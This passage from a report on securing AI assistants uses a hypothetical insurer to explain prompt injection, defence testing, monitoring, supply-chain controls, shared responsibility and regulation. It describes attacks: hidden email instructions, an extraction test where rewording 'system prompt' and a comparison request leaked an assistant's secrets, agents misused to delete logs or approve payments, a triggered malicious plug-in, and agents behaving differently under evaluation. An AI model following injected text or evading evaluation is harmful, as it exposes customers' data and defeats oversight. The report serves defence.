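Language models that read outside text have therefore overturned part of the access finding. Customers still cannot alter the supplier's training data or inspect a model whose weights the supplier keeps, although an attacker can practise on a private copy of a downloadable model, whose weights were never secret. But practitioners can no longer count on limited access to protect the data that these models read. In the 2022 survey, 11 replies dismissed evasion because an attacker could not reach the data that the model would read, and one participant relied on multi-factor login, role-based access and encryption to keep that data clean. Those controls are good when all inputs come from people with accounts, but a model that reads email can receive text from anyone. The insurer's assistant also gives an attacker some feedback,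 because the attacker receives a reply and can try again with different wording.

### Conventional controls at the insurer

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and managers, relays advice to give autonomous agents the same scrutiny as any other user. A routine review at the insurer might give the assistant too much access. Customer-service staff can open every policy because any customer may call, and the assistant does similar work, so it might well get a similar account.

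A more secure design has the application, which is ordinary software, choose the record. The application matches the sender's address to a customer, opens that customer's policy and passes it to the model along with the email. Because the model does not choose which policy to open, a hidden instruction in the email cannot give it access to another customer's. Fraudsters can forge a sender's address, so the application should also send replies only to the address on file.

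Network limits restrict what a system can contact. The NCSC advises organisations to remove internet access from systems that don't need it. ICAEW, the accountancy body, says in its account of an incident report from the AI Security Institute that organisations should restrict AI agents' access to the open internet. It adds that human review and good security practice were critical to limiting the damage in that incident. The insurer's application needs to reach the mailbox, the policy database and the supplier's model. If it can reach nothing else, a hidden instruction to send a customer's details to a website will fail. The details could still leave by email, because the application's purpose is to send email.

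Organisations can patch AI systems as they patch other software, except for a rented model, which only the supplier can change. LiteLLM, the connecting program that malware hit in March 2026, also had a security flaw that attackers exploited within 36 hours, according to Sophos (2026), a security company. They targeted the databases where it stored customers' keys to AI suppliers. An insurer that built its own application on LiteLLM would have needed to know that it was running the program and to update it within a day or so, which requires a good inventory but no knowledge of machine learning. The NCSC expects a surge of urgent updates because AI speeds up the discovery of flaws, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*.

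The insurer's incident plan should specify who can switch the assistant off, who cancels its keys and database password, and how staff will answer customers in the meantime. The insurer can copy most of this from its plan for any other system. It also needs a record of which emails the assistant read and which policies it opened, or it will not know which customers to notify.

Noticing the incident is harder. Alarms are usually set to detect a login from a strange place or an unauthorised program. If a hidden instruction misleads the assistant, the logs show its own account opening a policy, as it does all day. ISACA's article predicts that attacks on agents will exploit their broad, legitimate permissions in this way. The NCSC and its partner agencies in four other countries add that problems are harder to spot when an agent acts faster than people can review its actions, according to Infosecurity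 Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

### Limiting the damage

Critics of the software view object that its rules were made for programs whose instructions come from their developers. A model cannot reliably separate the data it should read from the instructions it should follow, so the insurer cannot eliminate prompt injection with a patch, as it could a flaw in a web server.

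Proponents of this view reply that security teams have always had to work with components they couldn't trust, and that they manage by restricting what those components can do. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend least privilege against attackers who plant text in outside content, along with filters and labels that record where each piece of text came from. They doubt that the protection from separate defences simply adds up, which is a reason to rely more on limiting permissions than on filters. A filter has to recognise an attack to stop it, but limits on permissions restrict what the assistant can do however the attacker words the text.

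This reply works well for the insurer's present assistant. If the application opens one policy per email and an employee checks every draft, a hidden instruction can do little more than produce a misleading draft about one customer's policy. That could still be costly, because the draft might promise to pay a claim that the policy excludes, and a tired employee might send it.

Limiting an assistant's permissions works less well as its job grows. An assistant that looks for fraud has to compare many customers' claims, and one that settles claims has to be able to move money, so the insurer can't remove those permissions if it wants the assistant to do the job. The insurer can require a person to approve payments above a certain sum, or decide not to give the job to an AI agent yet.

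The reply also depends on somebody at the insurer knowing which permission to remove. An ordinary access review checks whether a program needs the data, and the assistant does need the policy database, so it would pass. The head of IT would restrict it to one policy per email only if she realised that a stranger's email could steer it. The participant in Bieringer and colleagues' study who relied on Google's cloud may have had excellent conventional security, but it did not protect against attacks through the input to his AI system.

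## The view that AI is a distinct system its user must secure

On the system view, the gap in the head of IT's access review shows why AI should be treated as its own kind of system. Checklists written for other software don't cover AI's weaknesses, so the organisation that connects it to mailboxes and records has to look for them.

The insurer's payroll program does the same thing with the same input every time. A language model usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) of its reply partly at random from the likely candidates. The same email can therefore produce a harmless draft on Monday and a harmful one on Tuesday, and an attack that fails once may work on the tenth try. The supplier may also have replaced the model between the two days without announcing it. If the payroll program passes a security test, it will pass the same test again until someone updates it, but the insurer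 can't assume this about the assistant.

### Why prompt injection resists a complete fix

For nearly 30 years, attackers have broken into databases by typing commands into web forms. A badly written site pastes whatever a visitor enters as a surname into a command in SQL, a database language. A visitor who enters SQL instead of a surname can make the database return its records. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

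Many security professionals assume that prompt injection is the same sort of flaw as SQL injection and can be fixed in the same way. David C, a technical director at the NCSC, calls this comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). A database handles commands and data differently, so developers can enforce the separation. A language model receives the insurer's instructions and the customer's email as one run of text and predicts the next token from all of it. Developers can label the email as data, train the model to prioritise instructions, or screen incoming text for attacks. Each of these lowers the odds of a successful attack, but the model still reads the email the same way it reads everything else.

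He suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that someone without its privileges tricks into using them on their behalf. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable", so the organisation has to limit the damage instead. He likes a rule from an exchange between two developers on X, that a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges while it does so. The design in which the insurer's application opens only the sender's own policy follows this rule. He writes that if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, the job may not suit a language model.

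He bases this argument on how current models work, so he writes only that prompt injection "may never" have a total fix. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey), report that the field now broadly agrees that prompt injection is "not solvable, only containable", and that OpenAI has publicly said the same. They add that even the strongest designs, which restrict what an agent can do with data, leave the model as confused as before.

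SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after developers had put databases behind many websites without protecting them, and it took a decade of leaks to improve the defaults. David C also fears a similar wave of breaches if developers now build language models into most applications in the same way.

### How far defences reduce it

*INFUSE*, published in October 2026, is one of the larger tests. It combined 40 long tasks for AI agents with 56 attack scenarios that hid instructions in material the agents encountered while working. Across 19 models and 41,824 runs, a substantial fraction of the attacks succeeded. More capable models were not necessarily more robust, and models rarely refused an injected instruction outright. Filters designed to keep chatbots safe did poorly against attacks placed in an agent's surroundings. Stricter standing instructions, which the insurer could write itself,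 helped more than any other single measure, though their effect on how well the agent did its job varied by model.

Other tests have used a fixed list of attacks, which makes defences look stronger than they are because real attackers change their wording when they fail. *AutoDojo* (2026) generated attacks that adapt. Five defences had kept the success rate of standard, hand-written attacks close to zero on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, an old and small OpenAI model. The adaptive attacks got through all of them except Progent, which sits outside the model and checks the agent's tool calls against a policy. Attacks also worked considerably more often when the user's request was vague, so an employee who asks an agent to "deal with" an email is presumably at greater risk than one who asks for a summary.

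Progent's developers attacked their own defence, using a simulated user who approved whatever the system proposed, and reported that roughly 0.5% to 4.2% of attacks succeeded. A later re-test by LaunchSafe Research, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), used a weaker model that anyone can download, and also found that fewer attacks succeeded with Progent on. These results support the limits on permissions that the software view already recommends.

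### When the agent holds the organisation's keys

Prompt injection matters most when the model can act. In May 2026 six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK issued joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). In one of its invented examples, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only on the day the agent starts work. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments, while the audit logs look normal.

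In another example, an insider without IT privileges gets firewall logs deleted without breaking in. The insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also clean up the logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it to delete logs and nothing checks the permissions of the person asking. The same could happen at the insurer if a claims agent took requests from any employee.

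The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive work. But they tell organisations to handle AI security within their existing security frameworks, on the grounds that "AI systems are fundamentally IT systems". So the insurer doesn't need a separate AI security department. The system view differs from the software view in giving the existing department extra work.

### The UK Code and the European standard

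The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) starts from the premise that AI has "distinct differences to software", and gives data poisoning and indirect prompt injection as examples. It has 13 principles, from staff training to the disposal of old models, and assigns them to several roles. Developers create or adapt AI, system operators deploy it, and data custodians control the data it uses. A firm that only uses other companies' AI still counts as a system operator, so the Code applies to the insurer even though it bought its assistant. The insurer would also be a data custodian for its policy records, and a developer if it wrote its own application.

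The Code is voluntary. For organisations that choose to follow it, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. System operators shall keep an inventory of their AI assets, give the system only the permissions it needs, assess outside components for risks specific to AI, test the system before deployment and log what it and its users do. They should use independent testers and analyse the logs. An operator could therefore meet every monitoring requirement without anyone reading the logs. Operators shall also tell users before they update a model, which works when the operator chooses the update. If the supplier changes the model overnight, the insurer cannot tell its users beforehand. The Code only recommends that developers help customers cope with changes, for instance through previews and numbered versions.

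The UK then took the Code to ETSI, a European standards body, which published a nearly identical text, first as a technical specification and then as European Standard EN 304 223, adopted on 8 December 2025. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) includes the Code's warning that AI systems will carry a higher level of risk after an organisation has applied the controls. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse the standard and withdraw any that conflicted with it.

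Companies don't have to follow the standard either. The Estonian standards body's catalogue lists no directive or regulation behind the national edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). A customer could still make the standard binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract, and data protection law applies to the insurer's customer records anyway. In its January notice, *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026), the trade association techUK expected the UK to align its Code with the standard soon. In July the government still described that update as coming shortly.

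### Monitoring

The insurer should be able to reconstruct what happened to any one email. It would need to record the message exactly as the model received it, including white text an employee can't see, along with the standing instructions in force, the policy records the application retrieved, each tool call and its result, and the draft. It would also need to record the model's version, if the supplier discloses it, and what the employee changed before sending. David C similarly recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, which could include the model's full input and output as well as its use of tools.

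He pays particular attention to failed tool calls. An attacker will probably need several tries to get the wording right, so a run of refused requests may be the earliest sign of an attack. If the assistant asks for a policy that doesn't belong to the sender, the application should refuse and alert someone, since this should never happen in normal work. Other useful triggers are a draft that contains a web link or a bank account number missing from the customer's record, and a burst of similar emails from one address. If employees suddenly start rewriting more drafts, the supplier may have changed the model. The insurer can set an alert for this only after a few ordinary weeks, when it knows how many drafts employees usually rewrite.

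Different people should review different things. A security analyst can judge a refused lookup, but a customer-service supervisor will be quicker to see that a draft promises something the firm never promises. One of them should also read a random sample each week, because alerts catch only problems somebody anticipated. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a separate survey of attacks on agents, proposes measures that organisations could calculate from such records, including the rate of unsafe actions and the time taken to contain an incident.

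The logs would hold customers' letters about illnesses, accidents and debts, so the insurer needs to restrict who can read them and set a date for deleting them. It can't replace the logs with testing before launch because, as the six agencies warn, agents may behave differently during evaluation.

### Adversarial testing

A test should cover the insurer's whole system, not only the supplier's model, because the insurer chose the standing instructions, the tools and the permissions. The testers would work on a copy of the system filled with invented customers. They would first agree on what counts as a successful attack, such as a draft that reveals another customer's policy or promises to pay an excluded claim. They would then list the places where an outsider's text can enter, including attachments and any old correspondence that the application retrieves. At each entry point, they would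 try many differently worded attacks, run each wording several times because the model's replies vary, and record the numbers of successes and attempts.

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, show why the number of attempts matters. They gave a chatbot three made-up secrets and had a second AI system try to extract them. The attacker made ten attempts per round and based each new round on what had worked best. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing. In one example, the chatbot refused a request for its "system prompt" but leaked a little when asked for its "prompt instructions". The attacker then asked it to compare its instructions with a junior developer's and got nearly everything.

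After 250 attacks on each defence, several had leaked something but none had leaked everything. Five that relied on the model later failed almost completely, after roughly 390, 490, 840, 2,470 and 2,770 attacks. These failures were sudden and followed long periods in which almost nothing leaked. A tester who stopped at 250 attacks and looked only for a full breach would have passed all five.

The only single defence with no reported leaks was a filter in ordinary code that blocked any reply containing text from the chatbot's instructions. Its record of no leaks in 15,000 attacks is less impressive than it sounds, because the scoring counted a leak only when the reply contained the secrets, the chatbot's name or a run of words from the instructions. The filter checked for much the same text, so a secret spelled backwards could have passed the filter without counting as a leak. The combination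 of all the other defences, without the filter, did better than the paper suggests. It leaked 23 times in 5,000 attacks, and none of those leaks scored high enough to include even one secret.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1% and 300 attempts, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A system on which 1% of attempts succeed would therefore pass a 300-attempt test about one time in twenty. If all 300 attempts fail, the tester can say only that the true success rate is probably below about 1%, by the usual 95% standard. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts.

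If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Emails cost almost nothing to send, so attackers can try repeatedly.

| Test attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest true success rate still plausible (95% bound) | Chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
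| 100 | 2.95% | 95% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10% |

These figures are worst cases that a clean test can't exclude, and the real rate may be far lower. They also assume that attempts are independent and that the attacks in the test resemble those of real attackers. Repeating ten wordings 30 times each provides less evidence than trying 300 different attacks. Real attackers also learn, as the one in Deep and colleagues' experiment did, which makes the true danger greater than the table suggests. Damianakis and Psounis found that attackers in one public competition favoured techniques that the standard benchmarks undersample. If 100 independent tries each had the 0.5% success rate at the bottom of the range reported for Progent, an attacker would have a 39% chance of getting through. But that rate is an average, which may combine a few tasks that an attacker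 can nearly always subvert with many that are safe, so the insurer needs the results for each task.

The insurer should test again whenever the supplier changes the model, or the insurer changes the standing instructions or adds a tool. It should also run a small fixed set of attacks every week to catch unannounced changes. Small differences between runs are weak evidence that the system has changed. If a 300-attempt test had no successes before an update and three after it, the true success rate could easily be the same, since all three would fall in the same run about one time in four by chance. The insurer should still find out how those three attacks worked, because even one working attack needs a fix, whether or not the rate has changed.

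### Supply-chain controls

The insurer can't check a component it doesn't know about, so it starts with an inventory. This would list the model and its version, the application and the packages inside it, the connectors to the mailbox and the policy database, the accounts and keys they use, and the supplier of each. Under the UK Code, the inventory should also cover how these parts depend on each other. A bill of materials is a similar list that a supplier provides for its own product, ideally in a form that software can search. When the insurer hears of a flaw in a program such as LiteLLM, it can search these lists for the name instead of writing to every supplier.

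Pinning a version means requesting a specific numbered release of a model or package instead of the newest one. This prevents unannounced changes and keeps old test results relevant. But a pinned package misses security fixes, so the insurer must be able to test and adopt new versions quickly. A firm that subscribes to a finished product often can't pin anything, and may have to settle for a contract term that promises notice of changes.

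An organisation that downloads a model needs to know that it has the genuine file. Under the Code, developers shall publish a cryptographic hash for each model component they share. The hash is a short value calculated from the file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A digital signature also ties the file to its publisher. Neither shows that the model is safe, because a publisher could hash and sign a model that has a malicious trigger trained into it.

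Connectors need their own review, because they determine what an injected instruction can reach. Reviewers should ask who publishes the connector, what it can open and whether the system checks its permissions on every request. In another of the six agencies' examples, an agent that handles support tickets checks permissions only at start-up. After an attacker takes over its scheduling component, the agent keeps relying on the old approvals, and the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The text around a connector matters too. According to the agencies, agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and a tool can send instructions back to the model along with its results. Dehghantanha describes a malicious calculator plug-in that works normally until a particular prompt triggers it, so a reviewer who tested only its calculations would approve it.

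### Cost, scarce skills and immature tools

Critics of the system view can accept all of this and still object that hardly anyone can afford it. DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) gives some idea of what a UK firm could buy. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 50 companies that sell AI security services, out of 127 it had contacted. For 236 of their most popular services, the sellers estimated what a typical customer pays each year. The estimate was nothing for 35% of the services and £50,000 or more for 37%. Only 7% of ordinary software security services cost that much.

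The figures only weakly support DSIT's conclusion that cost is less likely to be a significant barrier for smaller organisations. The published results don't show whether the free services do the same job as the expensive ones, and the survey didn't ask any buyers. The prices are sellers' own estimates, and many said there is no average customer. For an insurer with 400 staff, £50,000 is about the salary of one more person on the security team.

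The complaint about immature tools is better founded. Sellers most often mentioned penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. For AI, this often included attacks on the model's behaviour. Among services for the period after launch, such as monitoring, none came up more than a handful of times. Many sellers described monitoring that was bespoke or experimental. Smaller sellers typically offered only one or two AI services, and some sellers were still at the proof-of-concept stage. The insurer could probably buy a test this year, but it would have to build much of its monitoring itself.

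Low demand is part of the reason. Sellers who saw little interest most often said that the client gave security a low priority, underestimated the chance of a breach, or thought its existing measures were enough. The last of these is the software view without the extra work. Few sellers answered this question, and they have an interest in blaming their customers. Still, 71% said that substantially more demand would lead them to offer more, and 51% said the same of legislation. So the shortage of tools that critics cite against the system view may partly reflect how few buyers hold it.

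Skills are harder to buy. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, who ranked standards for top-tier red-teaming as the second most cost-effective priority in AI security. The paper also notes that cost and a lack of organisational capacity can delay protection even when a fix exists. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and, as the paper discloses, could profit from its recommendations. But if experts still want a standard for good testing, a buyer such as the insurer will struggle to judge whether a test is good.

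Some of the work needs little money or expertise. An inventory can start as a spreadsheet. Damianakis and Psounis have released more than 440,000 attack instructions that anyone may use for free, and the insurer's developers could run several hundred of them against a test copy. This would catch the known attacks, but it is only a minimum because a determined attacker would adapt.

The lettings agency with 12 staff has no developers and won't do even that, but it can still use a working rule that Damianakis and Psounis report among practitioners. Under this rule, a model's own behaviour can't make an agent safe once the agent combines private data, text from outsiders and a way to send information out. If the agency keeps its assistant off the shared drive, it knows without testing that an email can't make the assistant reveal the tenants' bank details stored there.

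## Which risks the supplier can control and which the customer can

Only the lettings agency can decide to keep its assistant off the shared drive, and only a model's developer can retrain the model. Responsibility for most other security tasks is less clear-cut. On the service view, nearly all of them belong to the supplier. On the system view, the deployer has to take on many of them. On the software view, they should be divided as they already are for other bought software. Cloud companies have been dividing security tasks between themselves and their customers for more than a decade, and the organisations now doing the same for AI started from the cloud versions.

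### The cloud precedent

A firm with its own servers does most or all of its own security, as Microsoft noted when introducing its early guidance for cloud customers. When firms began to rent computers over the internet, they and their providers both looked after the same system, and each could assume the other had taken care of a security task. Cloud providers responded by publishing shared responsibility models. *Cloud as an Attack Platform* (2020) summarises Amazon's model as making Amazon responsible for the cloud and its users responsible for security inside it.

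How security responsibilities are divided between supplier and customer depends on what the customer rents. IT Pro's *Microsoft spells out Azure security liability* described the split in Microsoft's cloud. Customers who bought finished software looked after their own devices, user accounts and data classification. Those who rented a platform to build on also secured their applications, and those who rented bare computers took on the network controls as well.

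According to the U.S. Treasury's 2023 report on banks and the cloud, this approach makes it practical to serve thousands of clients. But it divides only the work, and the Treasury holds that a bank remains ultimately responsible for the security of all its information, wherever it keeps it. European data protection law has a similar effect, as *Getting Critical* (2022) explains, because the customer must decide whether the provider's basic security is good enough for its data, whether to add optional extras, or whether to avoid the service.

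Surveys by Oracle, which sells cloud services, suggest that customers often misunderstand the split. Oracle (2019) asked 456 respondents which type of cloud service had the most confusing shared responsibility model. The most common answer was finished software (54%), although it leaves the customer the least to do. Only 18% said they fully understood the model for every type, and chief information security officers (10%) were less confident than chief information officers (25%). In a later survey of 750 professionals, Oracle (2020) found that 8% of IT security executives said they fully understood the model. Full understanding is a demanding standard, and security chiefs may have rated themselves lower because they know more about what can go wrong.

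Oracle also announced that 82% of cloud users had suffered security events because of confusion over responsibility. This is much harder to believe, because each respondent would have had to know that confusion caused the event, rather than haste or a lack of staff.

Academic research gives the claim some independent support. *Unaware, Unfunded and Uneducated* (2023), a systematic review of research on small firms' security, cites two studies in which Alahmari and Duncan suggested that small firms saw fewer risks in the cloud partly because they wrongly assumed the provider had dealt with them. The review also cites research in which outsourcing improved firms' response to incidents, and a case study of firms that became more resilient after an attack because the attack led them to outsource. A small firm can therefore become safer by outsourcing even if it misunderstands which risks the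 provider handles.

Regulators have documented what happens when a customer neglects its share. The FTC, the US consumer protection and competition agency, has brought several cases against companies over the security of data they kept in the cloud. In one, the FTC alleged that employees and contractors at Chegg, an online education company, shared a key that gave full control of its storage at Amazon, and that a former contractor used the key in 2018 to copy data on about 40 million people. In every cloud table, the customer is responsible for such keys. It isn't clear from the case whether anyone at Chegg thought Amazon was looking after them.

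### Three versions for AI

Microsoft divides an AI system into three layers. The platform includes the model and the machines that run it. The application assembles the text that goes to the model and connects it to other systems. Usage covers what people do with the result. A firm that subscribes to Microsoft's Copilot is mainly responsible for usage, which includes training staff, controlling accounts and governing data. A firm that builds on Microsoft's AI platform must also secure its own application, and one that brings its own model must secure the model too.

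The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), uses five layers. It adds a layer for information, another for the companies that develop models, and a wider business layer that covers regulation. It also distinguishes eight roles, including data providers and the companies that run models for others. Its main principle is that each component should have exactly one accountable party, who answers for the work even if somebody else does it. For example, an AI product's developer is accountable for the product's connections to a firm's data, while the firm using the product is responsible for doing the work.

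The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security standards for cloud services, works from a list of controls. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes 247 controls in 18 domains, including a model security domain with 13 controls. *AI Controls Matrix v1* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025) defines five roles, each with its own guidance: the cloud provider, the model provider, the company that connects models to business systems, the application provider and the AI customer. The insurer with a finished assistant would be an AI customer, and also an application provider if it wrote the application itself.

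The three versions agree on the easy cases but disagree about prompt injection. In all three, the customer decides which of its staff get accounts, and whoever trains the model secures the training.

Under the matrix, providers must help the model distinguish instructions from data, for example by marking where each begins and ends. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) makes the customer responsible for checking this through audits or requests for documents. The insurer might not learn much this way, given how little suppliers disclosed on the GovAI Coalition's form. The guidelines are stricter about AI agents, requiring every party, including the customer, to limit what an agent can reach and to test those limits.

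CoSAI divides responsibility for a single attack among four parties. In its example, a prompt injection makes a public chatbot leak personal data from a database. The model provider is accountable for how susceptible the model is to injected instructions and for documenting that weakness. The platform provider has to keep different customers' processes apart. The application developer is responsible for checking inputs and restricting access to data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is responsible for deciding what data it could reach and for having an incident plan. Microsoft's page calls for one safety system in the platform and another in the application, so the work goes to whoever runs each layer, but it has no comparable breakdown of responsibility for this attack.

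A stricter standard of proof is hard to meet under any of these schemes. In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined 120 studies of AI delivered as a cloud service and mapped the boundaries between parties that don't trust each other. Most of these boundaries, such as the one between two customers of the same service, have a place to put a check. There is no such place between the developer's instructions, the user's request and outside content, which is why prompt injection is so hard to fix. Under the matrix, providers must therefore attempt a separation that no current model can guarantee.

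CoSAI's framework also applies its own rule of one accountable party inconsistently. For agents that act with little supervision, the application developer and the agent platform supplier share accountability. The main table describes the application on rented infrastructure as both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed", although the legend defines customer-owned as having no default provider controls.

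The insurer would also have difficulty with the part of the framework that covers prompts. For a finished product, the customer is accountable for the user's input and the application's developer for retrieved documents. An incoming email with the same white text and the same attack could be either, depending on how it reaches the assistant. If the assistant receives the email as the request it must answer, the email looks like input, and the insurer is accountable. If the assistant fetches the email from the mailbox while answering an employee's question, it looks like a retrieved document, and the supplier is accountable.

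*LAAF* (2026) offers a reason why neat divisions of risk between supplier and customer keep failing. It argues that none of the four parties it identifies (model providers, integrators, deployers, and overseers such as regulators) has a complete view of the system's behaviour or risk. The supplier knows how the model behaves in general but not what is in the insurer's policy database, and the insurer knows little about the model.

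### Who can act on the insurer's assistant

The table below applies the three ways of acquiring AI to the insurer's assistant. It shows only who can act on each risk.

| Risk | Finished assistant | Own application on a supplier's model | Downloaded model on the insurer's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses in the model | Supplier (or the developer whose model it uses) can retrain or replace it. Insurer can report problems or stop using it. | Model supplier can retrain it. Insurer can move to another model or version. | Insurer can adapt or replace its copy. The original developer can only publish a new one. |
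| Prompt injection through email | Supplier can filter emails and restrict what the application does. Insurer can limit connections and check drafts. | Insurer can redesign the application, filter emails and check drafts. Model supplier can make the model harder to fool. | Insurer can do everything except change how the developer originally trained the model. |
| Excessive permissions | Insurer, within the settings that the supplier offers. | Insurer. | Insurer. |
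| Leaked credentials | Insurer can cancel staff logins and the mailbox connection. Supplier can cancel any keys it stores. | Insurer can protect and replace its keys. Model supplier can spot odd use and block a key. | Insurer. |
| Logging | Supplier can record everything. Insurer gets what the product lets it export. | Insurer can record what goes into and comes out of the model. Supplier can record its own side. | Insurer. |
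| Malicious package or connector | Supplier can check the packages in its product. Insurer can refuse connectors. | Insurer can check its own packages and connectors. Supplier can check those behind its model. | Insurer, including the model file itself. |

Permissions are the only risk for which the insurer alone is listed under every arrangement, which counts against the service view. With the finished assistant, though, the supplier's settings limit what the insurer can do. If they allow access only to the whole policy database or to none of it, the insurer can't restrict the assistant to the sender's own policy. It has to choose between a dangerous connection and a much less useful product.

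Responsibility for prompt injection changes most across the columns. With a finished product, the supplier controls the application, which is the best place to put a limit. When the insurer writes its own application, setting that limit becomes the insurer's job. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang argue that models aren't hopelessly insecure, but that a better model won't solve the problem. They think models should become more robust, while applications should still limit what a model may do, verify its output and monitor it. With a finished assistant, the model developer and the application supplier may therefore both have to act before the insurer does anything.

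The insurer is least able to check a supplier's logs and the model itself. According to Zhou and colleagues, the customer can see what it was served and what it paid for only through the supplier's interface. They set two conditions that a customer should be able to expect a service to meet. Let M\*(x) be the range of answers, with their probabilities, that the contracted model would give to an input x, and S(x) the range that the service gives. The first condition is that the distance between the two, D(S(x), M\*(x)), is no more than a small tolerance ε. The second is that the bill equals the published price for the tokens used. A supplier that quietly swapped in a cheaper model would break the first condition.

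Little research addresses this problem. Among the studies that Zhou and colleagues coded, 44.2% concentrated on the model's behaviour, while 13.3% dealt with service integrity, availability and cost, or accountability. The true imbalance may be larger, because Zhou and colleagues sampled the work on model behaviour instead of collecting all of it. Customers could not on their own adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a dishonest supplier, so an insurer that wants proof needs the supplier's cooperation.

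If the insurer hosts a downloaded model, it can do almost every task itself, but only if it has the people. Microsoft advises customers to start with finished products, which require the least responsibility and expertise, and to build custom models only if they have deep expertise in data science and security. Microsoft sells the finished products, but its advice is probably right for a firm of 400 people.

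### Promising to act, and paying when nobody does

Suppose a hidden instruction in an email leads an insurer's assistant to draft a reply that includes another customer's policy, and a tired employee sends it. The supplier could have filtered the email, and the insurer could have restricted which policies the assistant could look up. Whether either had a duty to do so depends on the contract and the law, and the loss may fall on someone else.

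In its standard terms, a supplier typically promises reasonable security for its service. It seldom promises that the model will resist every injected instruction, and it commonly leaves the customer to check the output before using it. The supplier may therefore be able to reduce a risk without having promised to do so.

The terms also usually limit what the supplier owes if it breaks a promise. A common cap is the amount the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If the insurer pays £25 a month for each of 100 users, it spends £30,000 a year. If the leak costs £200,000 in investigation, notices and compensation, the insurer could recover at most £30,000 of that, even if the supplier were wholly at fault. Larger customers often negotiate a higher cap for data breaches. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, an English court can refuse to enforce an unreasonable cap in standard terms,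 but the Act doesn't cover every contract with a foreign supplier.

The customer whose policy leaked has no contract with the AI supplier and will complain to the insurer. Under UK data protection law, the insurer must normally tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach that puts people at risk, and it can't transfer this duty by contract. The insurer may be able to recover part of any compensation it pays from the supplier.

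Courts have treated a deployer's promises to its customers similarly. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate entity (CoSAI, 2026). The sum was only $812.02 and no attacker was involved, but a misleading reply from the insurer's assistant could bind the insurer for the same reason. CoSAI leaves consequences out of its framework and advises organisations to settle them in their contracts with each supplier.

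Suppliers disagree about whether prompt injection is a flaw in their products. In 2025 FireTail, a security company, reported to Google that invisible characters in an email or calendar invitation could steer its Gemini assistant. Google declined to treat this as a security bug, saying it depended on social engineering, meaning deceiving a person. Microsoft's published severity scale for AI flaws includes prompt injection and rates it as serious when an attacker can use it to take another user's data. A buyer could ask a supplier which position it takes, how it accepts reports and how quickly it would tell customers about a successful attack. The insurer would find the answers more useful than another certificate.

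### The EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act divides duties between providers, who develop an AI system or put their name on it, and deployers, who use one in their work. It applies to an insurer outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU and affects people there, as it would if the UK insurer sold policies in Ireland.

Most of the EU AI Act's requirements apply to high-risk systems. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as selecting job applicants or pricing life and health insurance, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law.

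The provider of a high-risk system must design it to resist outsiders who try to change its use or output, including through manipulated inputs. It must also build in automatic logging and supply instructions for use. The deployer must follow those instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and make sure any input data it controls suits the system's purpose. It must also monitor the system, report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. A company that breaches these duties can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

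An assistant that drafts replies about car insurance is probably not high-risk, so few of these duties would apply. The duties would apply if the insurer used the same model to set prices for individual health policies. The insurer could also become the provider, and take on the heavier set of duties, if it used a general-purpose assistant for a high-risk purpose that the supplier had not intended.

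The Act's division is close to the system view because the supplier and the customer each have security work that they can't hand to the other. But the Act covers far less than a working security programme, and an insurer could meet its requirements while leaving a database password in a public folder. Bregkou compared the Act with the 247 controls in the AI Controls Matrix and found that 50 had a full counterpart in the Act, 112 had a partial one and 85 had none. She attributes the difference to the Act's focus on matters such as transparency and human oversight.

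### Gaps, defaults and whose interests the tables serve

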